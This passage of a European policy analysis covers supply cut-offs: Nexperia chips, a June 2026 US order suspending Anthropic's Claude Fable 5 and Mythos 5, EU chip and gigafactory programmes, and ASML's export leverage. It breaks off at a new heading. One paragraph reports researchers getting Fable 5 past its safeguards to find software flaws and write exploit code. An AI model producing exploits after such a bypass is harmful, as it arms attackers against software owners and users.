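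The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. A day later the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block Nexperia's decisions under a 1952 law written to secure supplies in emergencies. He said he feared that the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving its technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court soon suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia managers. Karremans denied acting under American pressure, though court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave for Nexperia to avoid the blacklist.

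On 4 October China banned exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there. A shortage of these chips, which cost cents each, could stop a car production line. Carmakers had some stock, but few had approved a second supplier for every part, and testing a replacement takes months. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico on 28 October.

Relief again came from decisions in Washington and Beijing. After Trump and Xi met, the United States suspended its blacklist extension for a year, and China began to allow exports of Nexperia chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling this a gesture of goodwill. Beijing welcomed the step but also wanted the court measures lifted.

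The retreat did not settle who controlled Nexperia. Its Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant in October, and the plant had stopped taking instructions from the head office. In February 2026 Bits&Chips reported that China was pressing the Netherlands to drop the court case and, a day later, that the court had ordered an investigation into how Nexperia was run. Because the minister could suspend his own order but not the court's proceedings, a deal between the governments could not settle the whole dispute.

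### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access so they can find and fix flaws in their software.

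Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order to keep all foreign nationals off both models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the company had to disable the models for all its customers. The order cut off Americans too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

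The Commerce Department based the order on a new use of its power to control exports. It had held for years that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on grounds that concern military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

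Early reports linked the order to a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) posted on X. Anthropic later said the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the test and found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied Europeans a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

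The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not meet that standard.

#### What European governments did

The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. One anonymous source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of this, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, and Britain did not get an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated they would sooner lift the order for everyone than make exceptions for allies. According to the same article, Washington had reportedly wanted to force Anthropic to withdraw the models and had not been targeting Britain or Europe.

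A Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to get access to Mythos. Some reports said it already had access, but a source close to the talks told Agence Europe that Anthropic had made an offer and the two sides were still discussing secure arrangements. ENISA had a meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 June, planned before the order (Landauro (2026), in *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic on Thursday, EU Commission says*). By then Anthropic needed Washington's permission to give ENISA what it had offered.

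At the G7 summit in France that week, leaders discussed exempting a few "trusted partners" from the ban (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron also raised European access with Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, raised it with the Trump administration (PYMNTS, *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*).

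On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some trusted partners, all of them American according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House. The department lifted the order entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused harmless requests more often. The company promised the American government early access to future models, computing power for testing them and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It made no such promises to European governments, which had protested for two and a half weeks. The settlement addressed American concerns, and Europe regained access to Fable 5 when everyone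 else did.

Mythos 5 took longer. ENISA was testing it by September, about three months after Anthropic's offer, but did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The order explains only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic had been negotiating access terms since late May.

### How fast each cut-off hurt

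| What Europe lost or stood to lose | First serious harm | What softened it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for 17 EU members | None, but possible by 2027 | Chips already installed | Washington dropped the rule |
| Rare earths | About two months | Stocks and a few licences | US–China truce, for the October controls only |
| Chips packaged by Nexperia in China | About three weeks | Carmakers' stocks | US–China truce and Dutch retreat |
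| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same day | Older models that still worked | Settlement between Anthropic and Washington |

How quickly a cutoff takes effect depends mostly on how much of the product a customer already holds. A user of Fable 5 holds nothing, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Buyers of magnets and car chips hold weeks of stock. AI chips keep working for years after a sale, so a quota on new ones would have slowed Europe's growth without shutting down the chips it already had. Nobody can cut off a downloaded open-weight model, which helps explain why Chinese models appeal to people who worry about dependence on Washington.

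The severity of a cut-off also depends on how long it takes to find a replacement. Companies that lost Fable 5 could switch the same evening to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, or to a model from OpenAI, although they lost quality and had to repair some of their software. Carmakers needed months to approve another supplier's chips. Europe would need years to build enough mines and refineries to replace Chinese rare earths. On this measure, the rare-earth controls exposed the most dangerous dependence of the four, although the shutdown of Fable 5 was much more sudden.

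That ranking could change. The order covered only two models, both three days old, so few organisations can have come to rely on them. An order against all American AI, or against the American cloud services that run much of European business, would hurt just as quickly and leave users with far fewer alternatives. Washington has also restricted access less visibly. On the day the government partly relaxed the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and no one outside that group lost access they already had.

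### Why nobody threatened to withhold ASML's machines

No European government publicly threatened to withhold ASML's machines in any of the four episodes. Outsiders suggested it, including a think tank during the rare-earth dispute (Tom's Hardware, *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*) and the Dutch commentator Boekestijn in December 2026 (*Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*). Governments may have made private threats, but none of the outcomes looks like a concession to one.

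One reason Europe never tried to use its control of chipmaking equipment as leverage may be that a cutoff would take effect slowly. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they had, and their growth would slow over months and years. Stopping repairs and spare parts would hurt them sooner. But slowness can't be the only reason, because a credible threat can work before any machine stops, and investors would react to it within minutes.

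The harm also often fell on countries other than the Netherlands, the one country that could respond. Poland had good reason to fight the Diffusion Rule, but the Netherlands was among the allies that the rule favoured. German carmakers and parts suppliers suffered much of the damage from China's controls, so a Dutch threat in response would have put Dutch exports at risk mainly to protect German industry.

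Nexperia is the exception, because the Netherlands was a party to that dispute. The Dutch government could have offered to license ASML's immersion DUV machines, parts and repairs more freely if Beijing released the chips, or threatened to license them more strictly if it did not. There is no public sign that it did either. With car factories weeks from stopping, the government had little time to find out whether China feared losing ASML's machines more than Europe feared losing Nexperia's chips.

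## Europe's attempt to build its own AI infrastructure, 2023–2026

A region with its own chip factories, data centres and AI models is harder to cut off than one that has to buy them abroad. The EU has been trying to get more of all three since 2023. It has announced hundreds of billions of euros in investment, but expects companies and national governments to provide most of the money. Little of what it planned to build was running by December 2026.

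### The 2023 Chips Act

The EU adopted the European Chips Act after shortages during the pandemic had halted car production. The act aimed to raise the EU's share of world semiconductor production from about 10 per cent in 2020 to 20 per cent by 2030. The EU hoped for about 43 billion euros of public investment, but the Commission controlled only 4.5 billion of that, which was for research and for bringing the results into industrial production. National governments decided whether to subsidise factories.

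Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) puts approved state aid at 13.75 billion euros. The United States had awarded 33.7 billion dollars in grants under its own chip law by January 2025. *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), by the European industry association AENEAS, gives a figure of more than 52 billion euros for Europe, but this includes private investment.

ECFR's *Chips on the menu* reports that the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, called the 20 per cent target "essentially aspirational". The auditors pointed to a Commission forecast of 11.7 per cent by 2030. Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official, blamed the shortfall on huge investments elsewhere. He says in Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes* that the world market has doubled in a few years and Europe has kept its share. Europe had to double its sales to keep 10 per cent of a market that doubled,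 and would have had to quadruple them to reach 20 per cent.

The best-known failure was Intel's plan to build a 30-billion-euro advanced chip factory in Magdeburg, Germany. Intel cancelled it in July 2025, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said too few customers had committed to buying the chips. Bruegel considers the problem a general one, because most European demand comes from carmakers and industrial companies, which don't need the most advanced chips. The factory TSMC is building in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP fits that demand better. It will make chips with 12- to 28-nanometre technology, which is useful in cars but far too old for AI accelerators.

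### From InvestAI to the gigafactories

In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to bring 200 billion euros into European AI. Companies and investors had pledged 150 billion, and the EU was to add 50 billion, at first from existing programmes. About a tenth of the total, 20 billion, was for "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models.

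The EU already had smaller "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, counts 19 of them in 16 countries, at a cost of 2.6 billion euros. The largest uses JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

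The Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026, almost a year and a half after von der Leyen's announcement. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the terms. The table lists the current deadlines.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Final number of chips, compared with the largest AI factory | at least 3 times | at least 4 times |
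| EU money per site, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| EU money for the whole lot | up to €2 billion | up to €3 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Member states must at least match the EU's 5 billion euros for AI gigafactories, bringing public funding to at least 10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add another 20 billion. But *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the European digital policy think tank Open Future, points out that the EU has committed only the 1 billion for the first phase. The other 4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

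The EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, so the private partners have to finance all of the construction first. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. At that limit, 5 billion euros from the EU would correspond to about 29 billion euros of equipment (5 / 0.17), close to the 30 billion in the headlines. If member states only matched the EU's share, the operators would have to find other customers for roughly two-thirds of the capacity.

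*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) gives a size of at least 100,000 chips per site. Applying the tender's multiples to JUPITER gives slightly lower figures of 72,000 chips for each smaller site and 96,000 for each larger one, or 576,000 across all seven. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the whole programme would need about 1.15 gigawatts.

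The bidding has gone slowly. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the first deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids alone means little, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The next delay is a worse sign. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed until February to complete their budget procedures and commit money for the smaller sites. Eighteen member states had agreed to buy computing time when the call opened, but the Netherlands, where ASML is based, had not.

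Companies have been joining and leaving the groups bidding for the EU's AI gigafactories. In November, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton would bid together. On 4 December, the day after bidding for the larger sites was due to close, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a newspaper report that Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos had left the German builder Hochtief's group. The first gigafactories are supposed to be running by mid-2028, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026).

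### The sovereignty package of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed two laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, to reduce "structural dependencies" on foreign suppliers (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The package included a further 120 billion euros for semiconductors, 200 billion for data centres by 2036, and 100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), these are mostly targets for how much money to attract. They may also overlap with InvestAI, so adding all the announcements together could exaggerate Europe's planned spending.

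The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) would replace the 2023 law. It would support advanced chip design and manufacturing and limit the time for permits to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). It would also let the EU coordinate supplies during a shortage, which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, objects to. He argues that no region controls enough of the AI supply chain to steer it by deciding who gets chips, according to Blackman's summary in *ASML's warning for Europe*. Such rules could affect ASML, but the spread of chokepoints across Asia, America and Europe supports his argument.

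Chips Act 2.0 is not yet law because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. In July it was before a working party of national officials, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Proposal on Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The EU institutions want to adopt it by the second quarter of 2027.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is going through the same procedure and is at a similarly early stage. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. It also proposes four levels of sovereignty for cloud and AI services that public bodies use, with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's quality-control body, had doubts about the supporting analysis. Its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) includes a negative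 second opinion, although the board cleared the proposal to proceed.

### Mistral and ASML's investment

Mistral is the European company with the best chance of using large data centres to train general-purpose models. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023. In September 2025 ASML became its largest shareholder by investing 1.3 billion euros in a funding round of 1.7 billion. The round valued Mistral at 11.7 billion euros and gave ASML about 11 per cent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee.

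The deal connected ASML, Europe's strongest company in the chip industry, with Mistral, its best-known AI developer. Mistral gets money and an important customer in return for helping ASML with the software in its machines. It doesn't get special access to AI chips, because ASML has none to supply.

Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia, which also owns shares in Mistral. In June 2025 the two companies announced a European cloud service that would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, fewer than JUPITER has. Mistral is also planning a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX. The campus would be larger than all seven gigafactories, and much of the money would come from the Gulf.

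### What 15 per cent of the world's compute would cost

Europe 2031, the scenario group whose figures on current compute appear above, has forecast how much Europe could have by 2031. It expects about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide. On present policies, Europe would have almost 21 gigawatts, or slightly above 5 per cent, which is roughly its share today. The group proposes a target of 15 per cent:

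15% × 370 = 55.5 GW

55.5 − 21 = 34.5 GW more than Europe would otherwise have

In 2025, OpenAI put the cost of its Stargate plan at 500 billion dollars for 10 gigawatts, or 50 billion dollars per gigawatt, including chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar range of 50 to 60 billion per gigawatt that year. At 1.16 dollars to the euro, the Stargate figure is about 43 billion euros per gigawatt. The gigafactory programme is meant to provide around 1.15 gigawatts for 30 billion euros, or about 26 billion per gigawatt. That is probably too low, because the Commission describes its cost estimate for each site as a minimum and memory chips have become scarce.

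| | Extra capacity | At €26 billion per GW | At €43 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 GW at the end of 2026 to the expected 21 GW | 19 GW | €490 billion | €820 billion |
| From 21 GW to the 15% target | 34.5 GW | €900 billion | €1,480 billion |

The 10 billion euros of public money for gigafactories is less than 1 per cent of 1,480 billion. Europe would need about 30 programmes of the same size to close the gap. Even the Commission's 200 billion for data centres would pay for less than 5 gigawatts at the higher price if it had to cover chips as well as buildings. Daan Juijn, who worked on the forecast, says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) that the large American cloud companies spend about that much on AI data centres in a quarter.

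Comparing the whole cost with public money is slightly unfair, because nobody expects governments to pay for all of it. Europe 2031 proposes making Europe more attractive to American investors. It assumes that the extra data centres would mostly replace ones in the United States, and that the US share would fall by about 9 percentage points, or 33 gigawatts, which is nearly the entire gap.

The forecast also depends on several assumptions about world compute, which used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. The group expects growth to slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML cannot build EUV machines fast enough. It estimates that there will be about 700 machines by then, which could print 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if half their time went to AI. If ASML expanded faster, the world total would rise and a 15 per cent share would cost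 more.

The group also assumes that companies will build most of the European data centres they have announced, which might be optimistic. Europe's capacity would have to grow by 60 per cent a year to go from 2 gigawatts to 21 in five years, and almost double every year to reach 55.5. Most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 and 2031, and only if Europe had decided in 2026 to build it.

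Electricity is another obstacle. Running at full power all year, 55.5 gigawatts of capacity would use about 486 terawatt-hours, more than France consumes. The group suggests building where steady non-fossil power is available, such as Nordic hydropower or French nuclear power, or on old industrial sites that still have large grid connections.

### Who controls an American data centre in Europe?

The group wants Europe to build data centres because it thinks foreign governments would hesitate to restrict a continent that already owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. But the forecast counts data centres by location, regardless of who owns them. If American companies owned most of the new data centres, Europe could reach 15 per cent and still have little control over who used them.

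If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Germany with Nvidia chips, Germany controls the land, the permits and the electricity supply. It can tax the company, inspect the building and, in an emergency, perhaps seize it. But the company controls the administrator accounts and encryption keys, so it decides which programs run and for whom. It also has to obey American law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities make a company under their jurisdiction hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. In June 2025, Microsoft executive Anton Carniaux told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

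Washington could also order the company to stop serving foreigners. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 worked this way, and it would have had the same effect on models running in Frankfurt. Seizing the data center would give the German government the chips, but it would not restore the service, because the government would lack the keys and perhaps a usable copy of the model.

A European operator with the same Nvidia chips would be in a stronger position, as long as it had no American business through which Washington could put pressure on it.

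| What Washington might do | American operator | European operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | Within hours | No direct way |
| Obtain customers' data | By an order to the operator | Usually with European cooperation |
| Stop software updates and chip repairs | Effect grows over months | Effect grows over months |
| Block the sale of new chips | Growth stops | Growth stops |

The Commission accepts much of this. In a passage of its cloud law proposal quoted by Science|Business, it writes that "sovereign cloud" offers from American companies "do not address the core sovereignty issues". It mentions the reach of foreign laws and the possibility that a service could deteriorate or stop. But the proposal would still allow American providers at the less strict levels.

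The gigafactories also depend on American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for them. The tender also allows large American cloud companies to be main customers, and Open Future found that these companies' services may be exempt from the gigafactories' sovereignty conditions. Operators must present a plan for finding more European customers over time, but without the American ones they might not have enough business to finance the sites.

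### Keeping the ability to build a model

European governments could settle for being able to replace American AI in an emergency. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, call this "AI latency". The idea comes from countries such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium, industry and engineers to make them fairly quickly. Europe would likewise keep the people, data and computers needed to produce a "good enough" model if it lost access to the best ones. Ward-Jackson and McBride consider a fully European set of digital technologies out of reach, citing an estimate that it would cost 300 billion dollars and take ten years.

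One proposal is for a coalition of willing countries, each with a national centre of expertise in open-source AI. France might use Mistral for this, and Britain could expand its AI Security Institute. The coalition would run a permanent programme to adapt the best open-weight models, as Singapore has done for South-East Asian languages with its SEA-LION models. It would also share data and computers, train specialists and practise switching public services from one AI provider to another. Its members would agree in advance on what kind of crisis would trigger a larger effort.

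How fast Europe could respond depends on whether it adapts an existing model or trains one from scratch. Adapting a downloaded model can take days or weeks. The time to train a new one is roughly:

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved)

Training a model of roughly the scale of xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025, requires about 4 × 10^26 operations. JUPITER would take about 16 months to do this if each of its 24,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that. A gigafactory with 96,000 such chips would need four months. Both figures assume that the computers do nothing else and that the first training run succeeds.

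The American order of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so even the gigafactory would have finished long after it ended. AI latency would therefore be more useful in a long and general cut-off, but Europe would also be shortest of computers then, because American companies run most of its cloud services. A model that is ready to run is of little use without enough machines to serve hospitals, companies and governments.

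The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak in two respects. An old bomb design still works, while an AI model can fall well behind within a year, so Europe would have to keep renewing its reserve. And a country that can build a bomb may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Being able to replace American AI would make a cut-off less painful and therefore less tempting, but it would not give Europe a way to retaliate.

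Adapting open-weight models also creates a new dependence, because the best ones are mostly Chinese. If Beijing stopped its companies from releasing new models, the European reserve would start to become outdated. Agreeing on what counts as a crisis may be even harder. Ward-Jackson and McBride want something like NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. They admit that disagreement over the threshold could paralyse the coalition when it needed to act.

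### Securing inputs and concentrating on applications

Calcara (2026), a researcher at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), thinks Europe should put less effort into models, make sure it can buy the chips and memory it needs, and then concentrate on using AI well in particular industries. He expects most of the profit to come from these uses, because frontier models now cost more to improve and the gains are smaller.

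On hardware, he recommends closer cooperation with South Korea and Japan. European governments and companies would combine their orders for high-bandwidth memory and other scarce parts to become more attractive customers. They would also invest in smaller computers close to where people use AI, in factories and hospitals for example. On software, he wants common standards that make it easy to change providers, and shared pools of data for each industry. His main example is health care, because Europe has universal health systems with rich records. The planned European Health Data Space should make those records easier to use across borders.

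Europe could use AI much better than it does. The share of European companies using it rose from 7 or 8 per cent in 2021 to about 20 per cent in 2025, but most used it for tasks such as marketing and administration. More than half of large companies used AI, but far fewer small ones did. Many had run trials without going further, which Calcara calls "pilot purgatory". Using AI more could bring economic gains even without a European frontier model.

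The claim that frontier models are levelling off has held up less well. The best models seem to have improved faster in 2026 than before, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in hacking. If such jumps continue, a company with access to the newest model could have a large advantage over one with better data and an older model. Calcara himself notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving into specialised products for coding, business and cybersecurity. European application companies would then compete with their own suppliers.

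Buying inputs together may not help Europe much either. South Korea's chip capacity was reportedly sold out for two to three years when Calcara wrote, and American cloud companies can place much larger orders. Rules that make it easy to switch providers would protect a European hospital if one American company raised its prices or withdrew a model, but they would help much less if Washington restricted all American providers at once. AI latency is meant for that case, so Europe could combine the two strategies by using the best foreign models every day and keeping tested open-weight replacements on computers that Europeans operate.

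## Proposals to use what others need from Europe, 2025–2026

A region can also discourage a cut-off by supplying something the other side cannot do without. European think tanks call this strategy indispensability and contrast it with self-sufficiency, or making everything at home. Their usual example is ASML. In March 2025, 54 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to adopt indispensability as a goal, according to Institut Montaigne's *Autonomy or Indispensability?* (2025). That September, the EU's member states backed a declaration in favour of more "control points" like ASML's lithography machines.

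### The case for indispensability

Bruegel expects the strategy to help Europe in three ways. Europe gets a say when another power needs its cooperation, as the United States does for export controls on lithography. It can threaten to retaliate if another power uses a chokepoint against it. And foreign companies and governments that need European products have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and well supplied.

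Becoming indispensable should also cost Europe less than becoming self-sufficient. The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission’s public consultation for the Chips Act* cites ASML estimates that Europe would have to invest over 250 billion euros to reach 20 per cent of world chip production. Even then, it would depend on others for packaging, designs or raw materials.

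The record so far supports Bruegel's three claims unevenly. The Dutch had some influence over the timing and form of the controls on China, but no European government publicly used ASML as a threat during the cut-offs of 2025 and 2026. A foreign interest in Europe's stability is hard to observe, because its main effect would be cut-offs that never happen. One hint comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which let the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all important suppliers to the chip industry, buy AI chips almost freely. But it gave the same access to Denmark and New Zealand, which have no comparable chokepoint, and did not give it to 17 EU members. If ASML did earn better treatment, it earned it for the Netherlands and not for the EU as a whole.

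In June 2025 Institut Montaigne and its partners asked 50 people, mostly from the European chip industry, research organisations and think tanks, to assess four possible futures for 2035.

| Future | What Europe does | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| European Semiconductor Fortress | Aims to make the chips it needs at home | Unaffordable, and likely to provoke retaliation |
| Fortified Critical Sectors | Secures chips for hospitals, defence and power grids | Limited protection at a high price |
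| Continent of Choke Points | Invests in a few technologies that others need | Affordable, but leaves Europe exposed to shocks |
| Allied Autonomy, European Indispensability | Builds on its strengths within an alliance that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India | Most desirable and most realistic |

The participants preferred indispensability within an alliance, but they doubted that it would deter an export boycott by China or the United States, or a war over Taiwan. Their doubt is significant because many of them worked in an industry that would benefit from the policy.

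To maintain Europe's chokepoints, the Centre for Future Generations wants the Commission to identify the European products that the world's chipmakers depend on, down to parts such as vacuum valves, and to give the companies that make them faster permits and more state aid. It also proposes investing early in technologies that could become chokepoints. One is hybrid bonding, a precise way of joining layers of chips, in which the Dutch company Besi is strong. Another is photonics, which moves data with light instead of electrical signals.

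Europe could also lose a chokepoint simply because its companies leave. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Economist in 2025 that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants", and said that its leading companies might leave if they did not get the support they needed (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*).

### Who decides what ASML may export

The EU is responsible for trade policy, but its treaties leave national security to the member states, and export control involves both. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 therefore sets common rules and a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, while national authorities decide on individual licences. Bruegel's practical reasons for this are that national intelligence services hold the information such decisions require and that national officials know the companies better than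 EU officials do.

The division makes the Netherlands an easy target for pressure. Suppose a foreign government punished a Dutch licensing decision with measures that cost the Netherlands 20 billion euros. That is about 1.7 per cent of Dutch annual output but about 0.1 per cent of the EU's. If the EU made the decision, the foreign government would have reason to spread its measures across several member states, and each could bear its share more easily.

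Retaliation could still target Dutch exports, so making the decision jointly spreads the cost reliably only if the other members also share the losses. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a solidarity fund for companies that export controls hurt. It also wants governments to agree in advance on a set of retaliatory measures and the events that would trigger them.

Bruegel suggests a compromise modelled on the EU's rules for screening foreign investment. Governments would keep the final decision but share information, consult one another and hear the Commission's opinion. This would be easier to agree on than a joint decision, but Washington could keep pressing The Hague until it gave way. A joint decision would shift the pressure to whichever members depended most on American protection. It would also require the Dutch to give up control over their most valuable company's exports in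 return for a promise of support.

### How much compute a one-year halt would prevent

In the extreme case, the Netherlands would stop delivering EUV machines to American and allied chipmakers. The halt would have to cover Taiwan and South Korea, because factories there make most AI chips and their memory.

ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026 and plans to add 30 per cent for 2027, which makes about 85. Patel, the SemiAnalysis researcher, has estimated how many of these machines the AI industry needs. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of the 3-nanometre generation, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That is 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine can process 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so:

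passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 590,000

machines needed to make 1 GW of chips a year = 2,000,000 / 590,000 = about 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Europe 2031 builds on his estimate when it forecasts 700 machines by 2031, which could in theory make 780 to 870 gigawatts' worth of AI chips from 2026 onwards. Patel thinks chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. If the stock grows steadily from 275 to 700 over six years, it averages about 490, and 490 × 6 / 3.5 gives 840 gigawatts, which is within the forecast range.

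If half of all EUV capacity goes to AI, as Europe 2031 assumes for its more cautious estimate, a halt throughout 2027 would have this effect:

compute lost per year = 85 / 3.5 × 0.5 = about 12 GW

The loss would start after a delay, because chipmakers have to install and test a new machine, and the first wafers then spend months in the factory before the chips reach a data centre. The table assumes that this delay is a year and that ASML never makes up the missing deliveries.

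| Year | Missing machines, on average | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | about 42 | 6 GW |
| 2029 to 2031 | 85 | 12 GW a year |
| Total | | 42 GW |

The total is about 11 per cent of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for the world in 2031. Compute should be growing by about 25 per cent a year by then, so the halt would set global compute back by roughly six months. If ASML kept building machines during the halt and delivered the backlog in 2028, the loss would shrink to about 12 gigawatts.

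Chipmakers could reduce the effect on AI by making fewer chips for phones and computers. About 340 EUV machines would be in use at the start of 2028 instead of 425, and raising AI's share of their time from 50 to 63 per cent would make up for all the missing machines that year. Patel also expects ASML to become the tightest bottleneck only in 2028 or 2029. Before then, a shortage of memory or factory space might prevent chipmakers from using all the extra machines.

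Withholding repairs and spare parts would reduce the output of machines already in use. The 340 machines could make about 49 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year if they spent half their time on AI. Cutting their running time from 90 to 80 per cent would reduce that output by more than 5 gigawatts a year, and halving their running time would reduce it by about 24 gigawatts. It is uncertain how quickly output would fall, because chipmakers have their own engineers and spare parts.

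These losses are large compared with the price of the machines. At Patel's price of 300 to 400 million dollars each, 85 machines cost 26 to 34 billion dollars, while twelve gigawatts of data-centre capacity costs about 600 billion dollars. A Dutch government could therefore cause losses far larger than ASML's lost sales, but most of them would come a year or more later.

The halt would immediately hurt ASML, leaving machines worth roughly 22 to 29 billion euros undelivered. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports sales of 11.7 billion euros for the third quarter of 2026, so the halt would cost ASML about half of a year's sales at that rate. ASML's customers would also have a strong reason to fund a competitor, even if it took many years to build one.

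### How Washington could reply

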